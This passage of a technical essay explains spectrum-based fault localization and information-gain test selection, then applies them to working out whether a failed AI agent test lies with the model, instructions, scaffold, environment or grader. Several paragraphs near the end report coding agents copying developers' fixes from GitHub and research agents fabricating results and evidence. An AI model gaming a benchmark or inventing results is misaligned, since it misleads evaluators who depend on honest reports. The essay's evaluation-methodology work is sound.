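Researchers have also adapted the simple formulas to programs with several faults. *Improving Spectrum-Based Localization of Multiple Faults by Iterative Test Suite Reduction* (2023) reports that one such method, FLITSR, typically cut the number of fault-free components a programmer would have to inspect by 30% to 90% compared with the best ordinary formula.

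### Faulty code that runs and still passes

The deduction above depended on faulty code always causing a failure, but faulty code often runs without causing one. Gonzalez-Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a program that should divide a whole number by 15 and drop the remainder, but divides by 10 instead. For 20, the result is 2 instead of 1, so the test fails. For 15, both divisions give 1, so the test passes.

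A small change to the character counter shows how much damage this can do. Suppose c5 sets the digit count to 2, when it should add 1 to it. A text with exactly two digits will then get the right count by luck. If t4 is such a text and t2 isn't, t4 passes and only t1 and t2 fail. The Ochiai score of c5 drops to 0.5, seventh out of eight, and the healthy statement c3 gets a perfect 1. The logical deduction does even worse. It clears c5 because c5 ran in a passing test, and concludes that c3 must be faulty. (The full method of Gonzalez-Sanchez and colleagues allows for this by giving each component a probability of doing no harm when it runs with a fault.)

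In 2007, Abreu and colleagues measured how often a test fails when it runs a faulty block of code. They used the Siemens set, a standard collection of seven small programs with faults that researchers had planted. Depending on the program, between 1.4% and 20.3% of the runs that executed the faulty block failed, so most of them passed.

Even after Abreu and colleagues discarded enough failing runs to bring the failure rate down to 1%, the ranking still let a programmer ignore about 80% of the blocks on average. They attribute this to the large number of runs, since each program came with over a thousand tests. Over that many runs, a healthy block is unlikely to keep appearing in the failing ones by chance.

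Failing runs were the most useful. Adding more never made the diagnosis worse, and about six gave most of the benefit. Extra passing runs could help or hurt. They improved the ranking for one fault and worsened it for another, because the faulty block often ran in passing tests and so seemed less likely to be the cause.

However, these programs had only 20 to 124 blocks each, and each version had a single fault. For the largest program, the 20% left to inspect is about 25 blocks. In a large program, 20% would be too many blocks for a useful shortlist.

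### Results on real programs

For years researchers tested SBFL mostly on planted faults like these. In *Evaluating and improving fault localization*, Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2017) checked whether the results hold for bugs that programmers made by accident. They took 310 real faults from open-source Java programs, made 2,995 artificial ones by altering the same lines of code, and then retested ten published claims that one technique beats another.

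Seven of the ten claims held up on the artificial faults, but on the real faults four were reversed and the other six showed no significant difference. One of those six was the claim that Ochiai beats Tarantula. The two formulas did equally well on 232 of the 310 real faults, while Ochiai did better on 66 and Tarantula on 12. Earlier research had focused mostly on finding a better formula, but once Pearson and colleagues set aside differences between the faults, the choice of formula accounted for at most 2% of the variation in results.

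The biggest reversal involved Metallaxis, a technique that makes small changes to the program and checks which ones affect the failing tests. It came first on artificial faults and second to last on real ones. A similar technique, MUSE, came last on both, but its score was far worse on real faults. Pearson and colleagues explain that one small change can often cancel an artificial fault, which was itself created by a small change, but almost never a real one. About 10% of real faults also involve lines that these tools can't alter. This matters for AI evaluation because the easiest way to test a diagnostic method there is to break a harness on purpose, and success on planted harness errors may not carry over to accidental ones.

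On average, the SBFL formulas placed the first faulty statement about 4% to 5% of the way down the list. That is a good result for a small program, but in one with 50,000 statements it means reading at least 2,000. The result also applies only when finding one faulty statement is enough, and 76% of real fixes span several. When Pearson and colleagues required techniques to find every faulty statement, using a slightly larger set of 395 faults, even the best technique had to go 19% of the way down the list.

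In 30% of cases, the fix only adds code. This is a problem for SBFL because a missing line has no column in the activity matrix. Pearson and colleagues counted as correct any place where the programmer could have inserted the new code. The invoice task whose instructions never mention the output file has the same problem, because the instructions are in every run and the fault is a missing sentence.

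Keller and colleagues got much worse results on a larger program. They tried 33 formulas on AspectJ, an extension of the Java language with up to about 500,000 lines of code. They selected 88 of 350 recorded bugs, after removing entries that were feature requests, had no faulty line in the code, or couldn't be run or classified reliably. Only 11 of the 88 could be found within the 1,000 most suspicious lines. On average, a programmer would have had to open 250 files to find a bug.

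The tests were part of the problem. For 31 of the 88 bugs, no test ran the faulty lines, so no formula could have located them. But even among the other 57, the 11 make up only 19%. A harness divided into ten or twenty components wouldn't produce such a long list, so I would not expect this particular failure to carry over to AI tests. I would expect the problems of ambiguity groups and missing components to carry over, because they don't depend on the length of the list.

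### Do programmers find bugs faster with it?

All of these measurements assume that a programmer reads down the list and recognises the fault on seeing it. Parnin and Orso tested this assumption with 34 graduate students in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011). Each student had up to 30 minutes to fix a bug in a version of Tetris, and up to 30 more to fix a harder bug in NanoXML, a library of about 4,400 lines of code.

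In the main experiment, 24 of the students used a Tarantula ranking for one task and ordinary debugging tools for the other. They averaged 12 minutes 42 seconds on Tetris with the ranking and 14 minutes 14 seconds without it. On NanoXML, they averaged 20:16 with the ranking and 22:30 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. Among the ten students who solved both tasks, those with the ranking were significantly faster at Tetris (8:51 against 14:28). However, Parnin and Orso chose this subgroup after seeing the results, which weakens the evidence.

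The other ten students used the ranking for both tasks, but Parnin and Orso had secretly moved the faulty line for some of them, from 7th place down to 35th for Tetris and from 83rd up to 16th for NanoXML. Neither change made a significant difference. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect, but the click records suggest why position might not matter much. Students jumped around the list looking for lines that fitted their own theory of the bug, and some gave up on it after too many false leads. The original 83rd place for NanoXML is within the top 2% of the program, which would count as excellent by the usual measure.

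Recognising the fault was also harder than researchers had assumed. Of ten students who clicked on the faulty line and left usable records, only one stopped using the list then. The others kept using it for another ten minutes on average. The list showed them a line and a score, but not what was wrong with the line.

Later studies disagree about whether SBFL helps. *Revisit of automatic debugging via human focus-tracking analysis* (2016) reports a larger experiment with 207 participants and 17 debugging tasks. SBFL tended not to make the participants more efficient, and may have made them slightly worse at detecting faults. Xia, Bao and colleagues, in *“Automated Debugging Considered Harmful” Considered Harmful*, object that this study used artificial bugs in toy programs of at most 500 lines, which a student can read through.

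Xia and colleagues gave 16 real bugs from larger programs to 36 professional programmers. Those with no ranking took 26 minutes per bug on average. Those whose list had the faulty lines in the top five took 11 minutes, and those whose list had them in sixth to tenth place took 16. Xia and colleagues didn't use an SBFL formula to make the lists. They shuffled the lines that had run and then moved the faulty ones to the positions they wanted. The experiment therefore shows how much time a good ranking would save, but it didn't test whether SBFL can produce one, and on AspectJ SBFL usually couldn't.

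The participants also had less information than Parnin and Orso's students, who had a description of the failure. Xia and colleagues supplied only passing and failing tests, so any hint about the fault's location may have been more valuable.

*Revisiting the Practical Use of Automated Software Fault Localization Techniques* (Ang, Perez and colleagues, 2017) found only a handful of user studies in the six years after Parnin and Orso's. One of the more encouraging studies tested GZoltar, a tool that displays the scores as interactive diagrams of the program. The 20 or so people using it found a planted fault about nine minutes faster on average than a control group with standard tools. De Souza and colleagues report that software companies still rarely use SBFL and that most programmers debug by printing values and pausing the program to inspect it.

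## How do engineers choose the next test?

The accuracy of a suspiciousness ranking depends on the tests used to compute it. In the character counter, one more test would have lowered the score of the healthy statement c3. But a real program can have thousands of possible tests, and engineers have to work out which of them is worth running.

Engineers can choose the next test using sequential diagnosis. They list the possible causes of the failure and give each a probability. They then calculate how much each available test is likely to narrow the list, run the one that should narrow it most, update the probabilities and repeat. *Efficient Test Selection in Active Diagnosis via Entropy Approximation* (2012) compares this to a doctor choosing the next medical test. Hardware engineers used the method first, and Gonzalez-Sanchez, Piel and colleagues (2009), in *Prioritizing Tests for Software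 Fault Localization*, trace its usual measure of a test's value to a paper from 1960. Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DiagEval*, apply a version of it to AI agents that test software.

A complete test plan is a tree. Each test has one branch for a pass and one for a fail, and the next test can differ between them. Ünlüyurt (2025), in *Sequential testing problem*, contrasts these adaptive plans with fixed sequences, which are easier to write down but can cost more to carry out. Finding the best plan is NP-hard even with a single fault, and no known method does it quickly for large problems. Engineers usually settle for a greedy rule, which picks the best next test without looking further ahead.

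### Measuring the value of a test

Entropy measures how uncertain the list of causes is. If the causes have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy is

*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …)

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A list of *n* equally likely causes has an entropy of log₂ *n* bits, so eight causes give 3 bits and a single cause gives 0.

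The information gain of a test is the amount by which the engineer expects the entropy to fall. Since the test can pass or fail, the engineer calculates the entropy after each result and weights it by the probability of that result:

Gain = *H*(now) − P(pass) × *H*(if it passes) − P(fail) × *H*(if it fails)

This becomes much simpler under two assumptions. One is the single-fault assumption, that exactly one component is faulty. The other is that the fault is deterministic, so every test that runs the faulty component fails. Suppose *n* components are equally suspect and a test runs *k* of them. If the test fails, those *k* remain under suspicion. If it passes, the other *n* − *k* do. The gain is then

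log₂ *n* − (*k*/*n*) log₂ *k* − ((*n* − *k*)/*n*) log₂ (*n* − *k*)

If *x* stands for *k*/*n*, the share of the suspects that the test runs, this rearranges to

Gain = −*x* log₂ *x* − (1 − *x*) log₂ (1 − *x*)

*x* is also the probability that the test will fail, so the gain equals the entropy of the predicted pass or fail. The same is true when some suspects are more likely to be faulty than others, with *x* as the total probability of the suspects that the test runs. The two are equal because the result is uncertain only to the extent that the engineer doesn't know which component is faulty.

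The gain is highest, at 1 bit, when the test is equally likely to pass or fail. It is zero when the test runs all the suspects or none of them.

Choosing tests by information gain conflicts with the usual way of ordering them. Testers who want to detect faults quickly start with tests that run a lot of new code, because these are more likely to fail. Gonzalez-Sanchez and colleagues (2009) tried both approaches on a 13-statement character counter with one fault. The coverage-first order took five tests to find the fault, while choosing by information gain took three. Two of the five tests could not have changed the diagnosis, because one ran both remaining suspect statements and the other ran neither.

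Tests can also differ in how much time or money they take, so engineers often divide the gain from each test by that amount. The rule is even simpler in a case Ünlüyurt describes, where a system works only if all its parts work, the parts fail independently, and an engineer can check each part separately. To use the least time or money on average, the engineer should check the parts in increasing order of the amount each check takes divided by the probability that the part is faulty. A one-minute check of a part with a 5% chance of a fault (a ratio of 20) should therefore come before a half-hour check of a part with a 60% chance (a ratio of 50).

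### The character counter, one test at a time

Suppose the programmer has run only t1 and t2 on the character counter, and both failed. Under the two assumptions, the faulty statement must be one that both tests ran. That leaves c1, c2, c3, c4 and c8, which are equally likely to be faulty, so the entropy is 2.32 bits.

Test t5, the empty text, runs two of the five suspects, c1 and c8. It should fail with probability 0.4, so its gain is 0.97 bits. Tests t3 and t4 each run four of the five, everything except c3, and gain 0.72 bits each. The programmer therefore runs t5 first and continues like this:

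| Suspects left | Entropy (bits) | Gain from t3 | Gain from t4 | Gain from t5 | Test run and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1, c2, c3, c4, c8 | 2.32 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.97 | t5 passes |
| c2, c3, c4 | 1.58 | 0.92 | 0.92 | – | t3 passes |
| c3 | 0 | – | 0 | – | t4 fails |

The pass on t5 rules out c1 and c8, which a suspiciousness score could never do because both run in every test. t3 and t4 are now tied as the next test, and the programmer picks t3. It also passes, which rules out c2 and c4 and reduces the entropy to zero. The method now gives c3 a probability of 1 of being faulty, although c3 is healthy.

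Test t4 exposes the mistake because it fails even though it doesn't run c3. No single faulty statement can explain all five results unless it sometimes lets a test pass, so if faults are deterministic, the single-fault assumption must be false. But t4 had an information gain of zero at that point, so a programmer following the rule would have stopped with the wrong answer instead of running it.

Breaking the tie the other way wouldn't have helped. Test t4 would have failed, leaving c2 and c4 as suspects, which are also healthy. The last test, t3, runs both, so its gain would again have been zero.

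An entropy of zero therefore means only that one of the listed causes fits the results so far. The calculation can't show whether the true cause is missing from the list, so a programmer has to run some apparently useless tests to find out.

### Keeping combinations of faults on the list

One solution is to list combinations of faulty statements as well as single ones. Suppose each of the eight statements has a 10% chance of being faulty, independently of the others. The programmer would still run t5 and then t3, but c3 alone would have a probability of only 74%. Combinations such as c5 with c7 would account for the rest. Test t4 would then be expected to provide 0.67 bits of information instead of none. After t4 failed, c5 would certainly be faulty, together with c3 (47%), c7 (47%) or both (5%).

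A real program has too many combinations to list. SEQUOIA, the program that Gonzalez-Sanchez and colleagues built for sequential diagnosis, starts from the smallest sets of statements that could explain all the failures, then makes larger sets by adding one more statement to a small one. The larger sets matter most early on. After t1 fails, the seven single suspects alone give t2 a gain of 0.86 bits, but the correct figure over all combinations is 0.71. Including SEQUOIA's larger sets reduces the error from about 20% to 5%.

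Gonzalez-Sanchez and colleagues tested SEQUOIA on ten programs with planted faults and reported that it needed up to 80% fewer tests than a random order. Their detailed results use a slightly different measure. After each test, the researchers count the fault-free statements a programmer would still have to inspect and subtract the number that would remain after every test had run. They then add up these differences over the whole sequence.

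By this measure, with one fault per program, SEQUOIA cut the effort by about 80% on gzip and sed. It did worse than random order on four of the ten programs, though by only 1% and 4% on two of them. On tcas, a small aircraft-control program, the effort nearly quadrupled. With three faults per program, SEQUOIA did better than random order on eight of the ten and worse on two.

The losses came mainly from wrong estimates of how often a faulty statement lets a test pass. When Gonzalez-Sanchez and colleagues simulated test results that matched the estimates, SEQUOIA beat random order on all ten programs. They found that wrong estimates hurt the choice of tests much more than the diagnosis. They also found that on tcas, switching to random order after the first few tests solved the problem.

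With three faults, a version that kept only the smallest sets did worse than random order on every program. Choosing tests using an incomplete list of sets can therefore be worse than running them in random order.

### Does it beat simpler ways of ordering tests?

The best results come from a 2009 experiment whose conditions favoured the method. Gonzalez-Sanchez and colleagues simulated single, deterministic faults in the seven Siemens programs and counted the tests run before the first failure plus the statements a programmer would then have to read. Compared with random order, choosing tests by information gain lowered this total by 30% to 53%, while coverage-first ordering raised it by 12% to 35%. The experiment's design made both of the method's assumptions true, and the simulated faults were distributed across the statements exactly according to the starting probabilities.

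FLINT, from Yoo, Harman and Clark's *Fault Localization Prioritization* (2013), was given a harder evaluation. It runs tests in coverage order until one fails, then chooses the rest by entropy. To get probabilities, it divides each statement's Tarantula score by the total for all statements. For each remaining test, it calculates what the scores would be after a pass and after a fail. It weights the two outcomes by the shares of tests that have passed and failed so far, and picks the test with the lowest expected entropy.

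Like the simple method above, FLINT assumes one fault and repeatable test results. It also treats a suspiciousness score as proportional to the probability of a fault, although the score only measures association.

Yoo and colleagues tested FLINT on 92 faults in four Unix programs. It was significantly better than random order on 76% of the faults and significantly worse on 22%, but continuing in coverage order also did better than random order on 73%. FLINT was significantly better than coverage order on 40% of the faults and significantly worse on 42%, so its entropy calculation gave no clear advantage over a much simpler rule.

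An engineer may also not know exactly which statements a test will use until it runs. To allow for this, Yoo and colleagues repeated the experiment on 63 of the faults, using records from the previous version of each program. FLINT still did significantly better than random order on 70% of these faults.

### Generating a test that doesn't exist yet

If none of the existing tests can separate the suspects, the engineer needs new ones. *Entropy-Based Test Generation for Improved Fault Localization*, by Campos, Abreu and colleagues, describes EntBug, a tool that generates them automatically. It makes many candidate tests, keeps and varies the most promising, and repeats. It scores them by the density of the activity matrix, which is the share of cells that contain a 1. The target is one half because, when the suspects are equally likely, a test that runs half of them gives a full bit of information.

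Campos and colleagues illustrate this with a ten-statement program that classifies triangles. Its check for two equal sides compares the first and second sides twice and never compares the second and third. The six original tests all pass, and a programmer would have to read four correct statements on average before reaching the faulty one. As EntBug adds three tests, two of which fail, this number falls from four to two, then one, then none.

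In an experiment on seven real faults in Java programs, EntBug reduced the entropy of the ranking by 49% on average and the number of candidates to inspect by 91%, compared with the original tests. Campos and colleagues decided whether each new test passed by comparing the faulty program's output with that of the repaired version. A programmer who is still looking for the fault has no repaired version, so a person would usually have to judge each result.

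Density is also a crude target. If every test runs the same half of a program, the density is exactly one half, but the tests can't distinguish any two statements within that half. The original tests for Commons Compress, a library for compressed files, had a density of 0.556, close to the ideal, but they were so alike that a programmer would have had to inspect 36 statements on average. For a fault in a mathematics library, the first generated tests improved the density but made the ranking worse, because they all passed.

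The information gain formula is based on covering half of the current suspects, whereas EntBug is based on covering half of the whole program. Once a test has failed, many components are no longer plausible suspects, so effort spent telling them apart is wasted.

### Splitting the ambiguity group that matters

*FDG* (An and Yoo, 2022) proposes choosing tests that split the most suspicious ambiguity groups, which are sets of components with identical columns. It gives an example with five components, e1 to e5, where e3 is faulty. After three tests, e3 and e4 form one group with an Ochiai score of 1, and e1 and e2 form another with a score of 0.71.

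A test that runs both e3 and e4, or neither, leaves them tied. A test that runs only e1 from the other pair splits a less suspicious group. The most useful test runs e3 without e4. It fails, so e4 is missing from one of the three failures, and e4's score drops to 0.82 while e3's stays at 1.

FDG, short for "fault diagnosability gain", gives each possible test a score with two parts:

FDG = ½ × Split + ½ × Cover

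Split is higher when the test would leave fewer healthy components to inspect within the suspicious groups. If a fault is equally likely to be anywhere in a group of *g* components, a programmer who inspects them in random order will look at an average of (*g* − 1)/2 healthy ones before finding it. For the group of five suspects in the character counter, the expected waste is therefore two inspections. Test t5 divides them into groups of two and three, which lowers the expected waste to 0.8, while t3 divides them into groups of four and one, which lowers it to 1.2. So t5 has the higher Split, just as it had the higher information gain.

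A test's cover is higher when it runs more of the components that are already suspicious. If a test with high cover passes, it lowers the suspiciousness scores of many healthy components at once.

An and Yoo compared FDG with nine earlier measures on 351 real faults in Java programs. They began with a single failing test for each fault, used each measure to add ten tests written by the programs' developers, and ranked the methods (named blocks of code) with Ochiai. This table gives the number of faults for which a faulty method came first, or in the top ten:

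| Tests used | Faulty method first | Faulty method in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| One failing test only | 4 | 65 |
| Ten more chosen by FLINT | 11 | 86 |
| Ten more chosen by EntBug's density measure | 12 | 101 |
| Ten more chosen to create the most ambiguity groups | 39 | 149 |
| Ten more chosen for similarity to the failing tests | 50 | 195 |
| Ten more chosen by FDG | 68 | 222 |
| All tests (about 4,200 on average) | 110 | 277 |

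Eleven tests chosen with FDG thus achieved 80% of the top-ten results that the full set of thousands did. The two entropy-based measures did badly. FLINT predicts the next result from the failure rate so far, which began at 100% because the first test had failed. EntBug favoured whichever test ran the most code, because each test ran only a small part of the program and the density was always far below one half. Both measures were based on sound information theory but used a poor estimate of how likely the next test was to fail.

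Choosing tests only for their similarity to failing tests worked much better than either. If a similar test passes, it rules out many of the suspected components, and the fault is probably in the few components that differ between the two tests.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Learning a Precise Measurement for Fault Diagnosis Capability of Test Cases*, trained a model to balance the same two aims, splitting groups and covering suspects. The model performed about as well as FDG without needing the results of the tests it had already chosen. In one of their examples, the rule that creates the most groups chose ten tests that split up non-faulty methods but left the faulty one tied with two others. The trained model first chose tests that ran most of the suspects, then tests that split the remaining groups, and the faulty method ranked first after four tests.

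An and Yoo also tried FDG on automatically generated tests, where a person must decide whether each result is correct. They simulated this person with the repaired program. After ten judgements, a faulty method ranked first for 58 of the 349 faults, up from 5. When they randomly made up to 30% of the judgements wrong, the rankings were less accurate, but additional tests still improved them.

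## What would the method look like for a failed AI test?

To apply these methods to a failed capability test, an evaluator first has to choose the components. The natural choice is the five places where a failure can start: the model, the instructions, the scaffold, the environment and the grader. Wang and colleagues sort the faults in their audit into instruction, environment and grading faults (they call the last group "evaluation") and give a simple example of each. In the first, the prompt specifies sorted records, but the test requires a second sort key that isn't in the prompt. In the second, the prompt requires the agent to search a project's history with git, which isn't installed. In the third, the test rejects correct output because it lacks a final line break.

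The first row of the activity matrix is the failed run, which used all five parts. Rerunning the same test is the easiest way to add rows, but every rerun also uses all five parts. The columns stay identical and form a single ambiguity group, so every formula gives all five parts the same score.

Reruns do show how persistent a failure is. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, when a frontier model fails every one of many attempts, such as a hundred, the task is usually broken. OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified partly supports this, although about 40% of the tasks that o3 kept failing had no material flaw. A persistent failure is a reason to suspect the harness, but it doesn't identify the faulty part. Anthropic also warns that runs affected by the same limit, such as too little memory, aren't independent. Ten failures on one overloaded machine may therefore provide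 little more evidence than one failure.

### Probes that take a part away

To make the columns differ, the evaluator has to run the test with a part removed or replaced. A probe is a follow-up run designed to distinguish between explanations of a failure. The idea is much older than AI agents. *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (Breese and Heckerman, 2013) describes a computer that can't print to a network printer. The fault could be in the computer or the network, so the user tries printing locally. A successful print rules out many faults in the computer's own setup, while a failed one makes such a fault more likely.

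Four probes are available for most agent tests. This is the activity matrix they produce:

| Run | Model | Instructions | Scaffold | Environment | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run, or any rerun | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reference solution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Another model in the same harness | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Same model, new instructions and scaffold | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
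| Original run, regraded by hand | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A 0 means that the original part was absent, whether or not the evaluator put in a substitute. The method therefore assumes that every substitute works.

### What each result would show

A reference solution is a known correct solution that a script carries out in the environment and the grader scores as usual. In the invoice example, the script would write the correct total to total.txt in the results folder. *Anchor* (2026), which builds tasks in the business software Odoo, starts agent runs and reference solutions from the same prepared state and gives both to the same grader. *ContractBench* (2026) admits a task only if its reference solution passes. The reference solutions for all 33 tasks passed on each of ten random seeds.

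If the reference solution fails, the environment or the grader is faulty (or the solution itself is out of date), and the original failure is no longer good evidence against the model. If it passes, the task can be solved and the grader accepts at least one correct answer. The grader may still reject other correct answers, so Anthropic's claim that a reference solution verifies that the graders are correctly configured is too strong. In the pylint task from SWE-bench Verified, the developers' own fix passes, but the hidden tests reject correct fixes that use another function name. Anthropic's post also mentions a CORE-Bench grader that penalised the answer 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…, and a reference solution with all the digits would have passed.

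A fault in the environment can go undetected in the same way. If the agent needs git and it isn't installed, a reference solution that copies the finished fix into place will still pass because it never calls git.

Running another model in the same harness tests whether any model can pass under the original conditions. If the second model passes, the instructions, scaffold, environment and grader can all support a success, which points to the first model as the source of the failure. The evaluator should check that the pass is genuine, because a second model that copies the answer would make the first look incapable without good evidence. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) gave coding agents web access in early runs, but discarded those runs because the agents fetched the original developers' fix from GitHub in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models.

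If the second model also fails, the harness may be faulty, or neither model can do the task. It helps to choose a second model with a strong record on similar tasks. For a public benchmark, the leaderboard may already contain its result, in which case no new run is needed. The harness may also suit one model better than another. With CORE-Agent, Claude Opus 4.1 scored higher than Opus 4.5, so this probe could have led an evaluator to blame Opus 4.5 for failures that went away in Claude Code.

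The opposite probe keeps the model and replaces the instructions and scaffold. A pass points to the original instructions or scaffold, but the matrix can't show whether they contained a harness error or just failed to elicit an ability. Somebody has to read the transcript or the scaffold's code to find out. If the test still fails, the fault could be in the model, the environment or the grader.

This probe depends heavily on what the new instructions contain. Suppose the invoice task never mentions the output file. An evaluator who rewrites the prompt without looking at the grader will fail to mention the file again, the model will fail again, and the result will wrongly count against the model. Someone who has compared the task with the grader has to write the new instructions.

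A pass after a scaffold change could also be luck. Liu and Han ran seven models in three scaffolds (which they call harnesses) on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and reran many of the setups unchanged. At the median, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same setup. Changing the model altered 26%. A single changed result is therefore very weak evidence that the scaffold made a difference.

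Regrading is often the easiest probe because it needs no new run. A person examines the records of the original run and decides whether the model did the task. If the person passes the run, the grader was wrong. If not, the grader is ruled out, and the fault could be in any of the other four parts. Regrading depends on good records. In the computer-use audit, removing the screenshots hid nearly half of the grader errors.

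When there are many runs to regrade, a second, automated grader could replace the person. *Veritas* (2026) describes software that writes a grader from the task statement and the starting environment, without seeing the reference solution or the official tests. The paper scores these graders by their agreement with the benchmark's own verdicts, so when a grader and the benchmark disagree, a person still has to decide which is right.

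Sometimes a regrade shows only that the instructions and the grader don't match. If the invoice task never asked for a file, a fair person would pass the run and blame the grader. But the evaluator could repair the task equally well by changing the instructions to ask for one. Wang and colleagues face the same choice with the sorting task, and they count the unnamed sort key as a fault in the instructions.

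Evaluators can also test the grader with cases whose answers they already know. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, planted 21 defects in the grading of each of three targets. Eight checks, including three with known answers, caught 56 of the 63 combinations of defect and target and flagged nothing in the unaltered version. None of the checks caught a grader that was too lenient about numbers. Because these faults were planted, Pearson and colleagues' results on real bugs are a reason for caution. Chen also found that the method did not transfer to a separately built benchmark.

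### Parts the probes can't separate

The instructions and the scaffold have identical columns in the matrix above, so the four probes cannot separate them. The evaluator could separate them by changing one and keeping the other, or by sending the reference solution's commands through the scaffold as if the model had written them. The second approach would use the scaffold, the environment and the grader, but not the instructions.

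Every run uses the environment, so a probe that leaves it out would need a freshly built machine, or at least a different one. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, lists changing the environment, the agent or the harness as controlled changes an engineer can make to see whether the failure follows the candidate.

Published comparisons can also contain ambiguity groups. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 100 research tasks with eight combinations of model and scaffold. Six of the models ran only in Claude Code, gpt-5-mini ran only in Codex, and gemini-3.5-flash ran only in Gemini CLI. The columns for gpt-5-mini and Codex are therefore identical. Runs with gpt-5-mini had the most cases of invented evidence, 61 compared with a low of 13 for glm-5.2, but we can't tell from these data whether the model or Codex was responsible. Fabricated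 results ranged from 3 to 36 cases among models that all ran in Claude Code, so a difference in scaffold can't explain that range.

Running one model in several scaffolds, and one scaffold with several models, separates scaffold failures from model failures, as Fei and colleagues write, but their list of combinations has no model in more than one scaffold. They also attribute the agents' main weakness to the models because the same failure patterns recur in all eight combinations. However, no single model was used in all eight, while the six-stage procedure and the AI judge that labelled the failures were. The models may well share a weakness, but a fault in the common parts of the test could produce the same pattern.

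### An ideal diagnosis

Suppose exactly one of the five parts is faulty, every run that uses it fails, and every other run passes. If the five parts are equally suspect, the entropy is 2.32 bits. The table gives the information gain of each possible first step, along with the gain when the model is the main suspect:

| Probe | Gain if all parts are equally suspect (bits) | Gain if the model has probability 0.8 (bits) |
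|---|---|---|
| Rerun | 0 | 0 |
| Reference solution | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Another model in the same harness | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Same model, new instructions and scaffold | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Regrading by hand | 0.72 | 0.29 |

If all five suspects are equally likely to be at fault, the reference solution and the run with new instructions and scaffold are equally useful first tests. The reference solution uses two of the suspects and the other run uses three, so each splits the five into groups of two and three. The reference solution is usually simpler to run, and starting with it fits Jarmak's advice to rule out the evaluator and the execution environment before blaming the agent.

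If the reference solution fails, the fault is in the environment or the grader, not the model. Regrading the original run then distinguishes an environment fault from a grader fault, which provides 1 bit of information.

If the reference solution passes, the model, the instructions and the scaffold remain as possible causes, with an entropy of 1.58 bits. Running the same model with new instructions in a new scaffold gains 0.92 bits. If that run fails, the model is at fault, and if it passes, the fault lies in either the instructions or the scaffold, but the evaluator can't yet tell which. The evaluator therefore needs at most two probes to determine whether the model is to blame.

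SBFL would give the same result if the evaluator ran all four probes. With a faulty model, the original run, the new-scaffold run and the regrade fail, while the other two runs pass. The Ochiai scores are 1 for the model, 0.77 for the environment, 0.67 for the instructions and the scaffold, and 0.58 for the grader. The environment has no fault and ranks second only because it was in every run.

The information gain in the table measures progress towards identifying the faulty part. An evaluator who only wants to know whether the model is at fault would do better to run another model. Under the same ideal assumptions, the second model passes if the first was at fault and fails otherwise, so one run is enough. That run provides 0.72 bits about whether the model is at fault, while running the reference solution provides only 0.17.

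The best test to run also depends on the starting probabilities. In the computer-use audit, 122 of the 150 failures (81%) were genuine, so an evaluator might give the model a probability of 0.8 and each of the other parts 0.05. Running another model then also has the highest information gain for identifying the faulty part, at 0.72 bits compared with 0.47 for running the reference solution.

This advantage depends on the second model being able to do the task. If it has only a 50% chance of having the ability, it will pass with probability 0.4, and the entropy of that result is 0.97 bits. Of this, 0.8 bits is uncertainty about the second model, which leaves a gain of 0.17 bits. The second model has to be about 90% likely to have the ability before this probe beats the reference solution.

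The time each probe takes can also reverse the order. If replaying a reference solution takes two minutes and a full run of another model takes thirty (invented figures), the replay provides 0.23 bits per minute and the other model's run 0.02. An evaluator who has a reference solution should nearly always replay it first, even when the model is the most likely cause of the failure.

### FlakyLoc and the hidden button

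Software testers have already used SBFL on settings instead of lines of code. In *FlakyLoc*, Morán, Augusto and colleagues (2020) used it to look for the cause of failures in a flaky test, one that both passes and fails on unchanged code. They listed features of the test environment that might matter, ran the test with different combinations, and calculated a suspiciousness score for each setting.

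Morán and colleagues tried this on one real test from FullTeaching, a web platform for online lessons. The test logs in, opens the settings menu and logs out. It passed on the tester's own computer but failed on the server that ran the tests automatically. According to the error message, the program had waited ten seconds for the settings button to appear, so they suspected a timeout.

They varied the memory, the number of processor cores, the browser and the screen size. These settings have 24 possible combinations, but six runs were enough to include every pair of settings at least once. Three of the six failed:

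| Setting | Failing runs (of 3) | Passing runs (of 3) | Ochiai | Tarantula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 × 600 screen | 2 | 0 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Chrome; 4 cores; 90 MB of memory (each) | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1024 × 768 screen | 1 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Firefox; 1 core; 240 MB of memory (each) | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2560 × 1024 screen | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Both formulas ranked the small screen first, and it was the main cause. On a small screen, the website moves the settings button into a menu, where the test couldn't find it. Morán and colleagues made the test maximise the browser window, which reduced the failures from three in six to two in six. Both remaining failures were on the 800 × 600 screen, whose score rose to 1 by both formulas. The failures stopped when they kept the screen at a large size.

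The ranking helped less with the third failure, which occurred only with a combination of settings. At 1024 × 768, the button disappeared in Chrome but not in Firefox. Chrome ranked second, but it tied with two unrelated settings, and Morán and colleagues had to look at the screen to see what was happening.

The evaluation also covers only one test, and Morán and colleagues acknowledge that the same combination might fail on one occasion and pass on another. If the run with Firefox on the small screen had passed by chance, the result would have misled them, because Chrome and low memory would have tied for first place with an Ochiai score of 0.82 and the small screen would have dropped to 0.5.

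An evaluator could copy this design by preparing two versions of each of the five parts. Testing every combination would take 32 runs, but six are enough to run each version of one part with both versions of every other part. No two parts can then have identical columns. The comparison by Fei and colleagues lacked this property.

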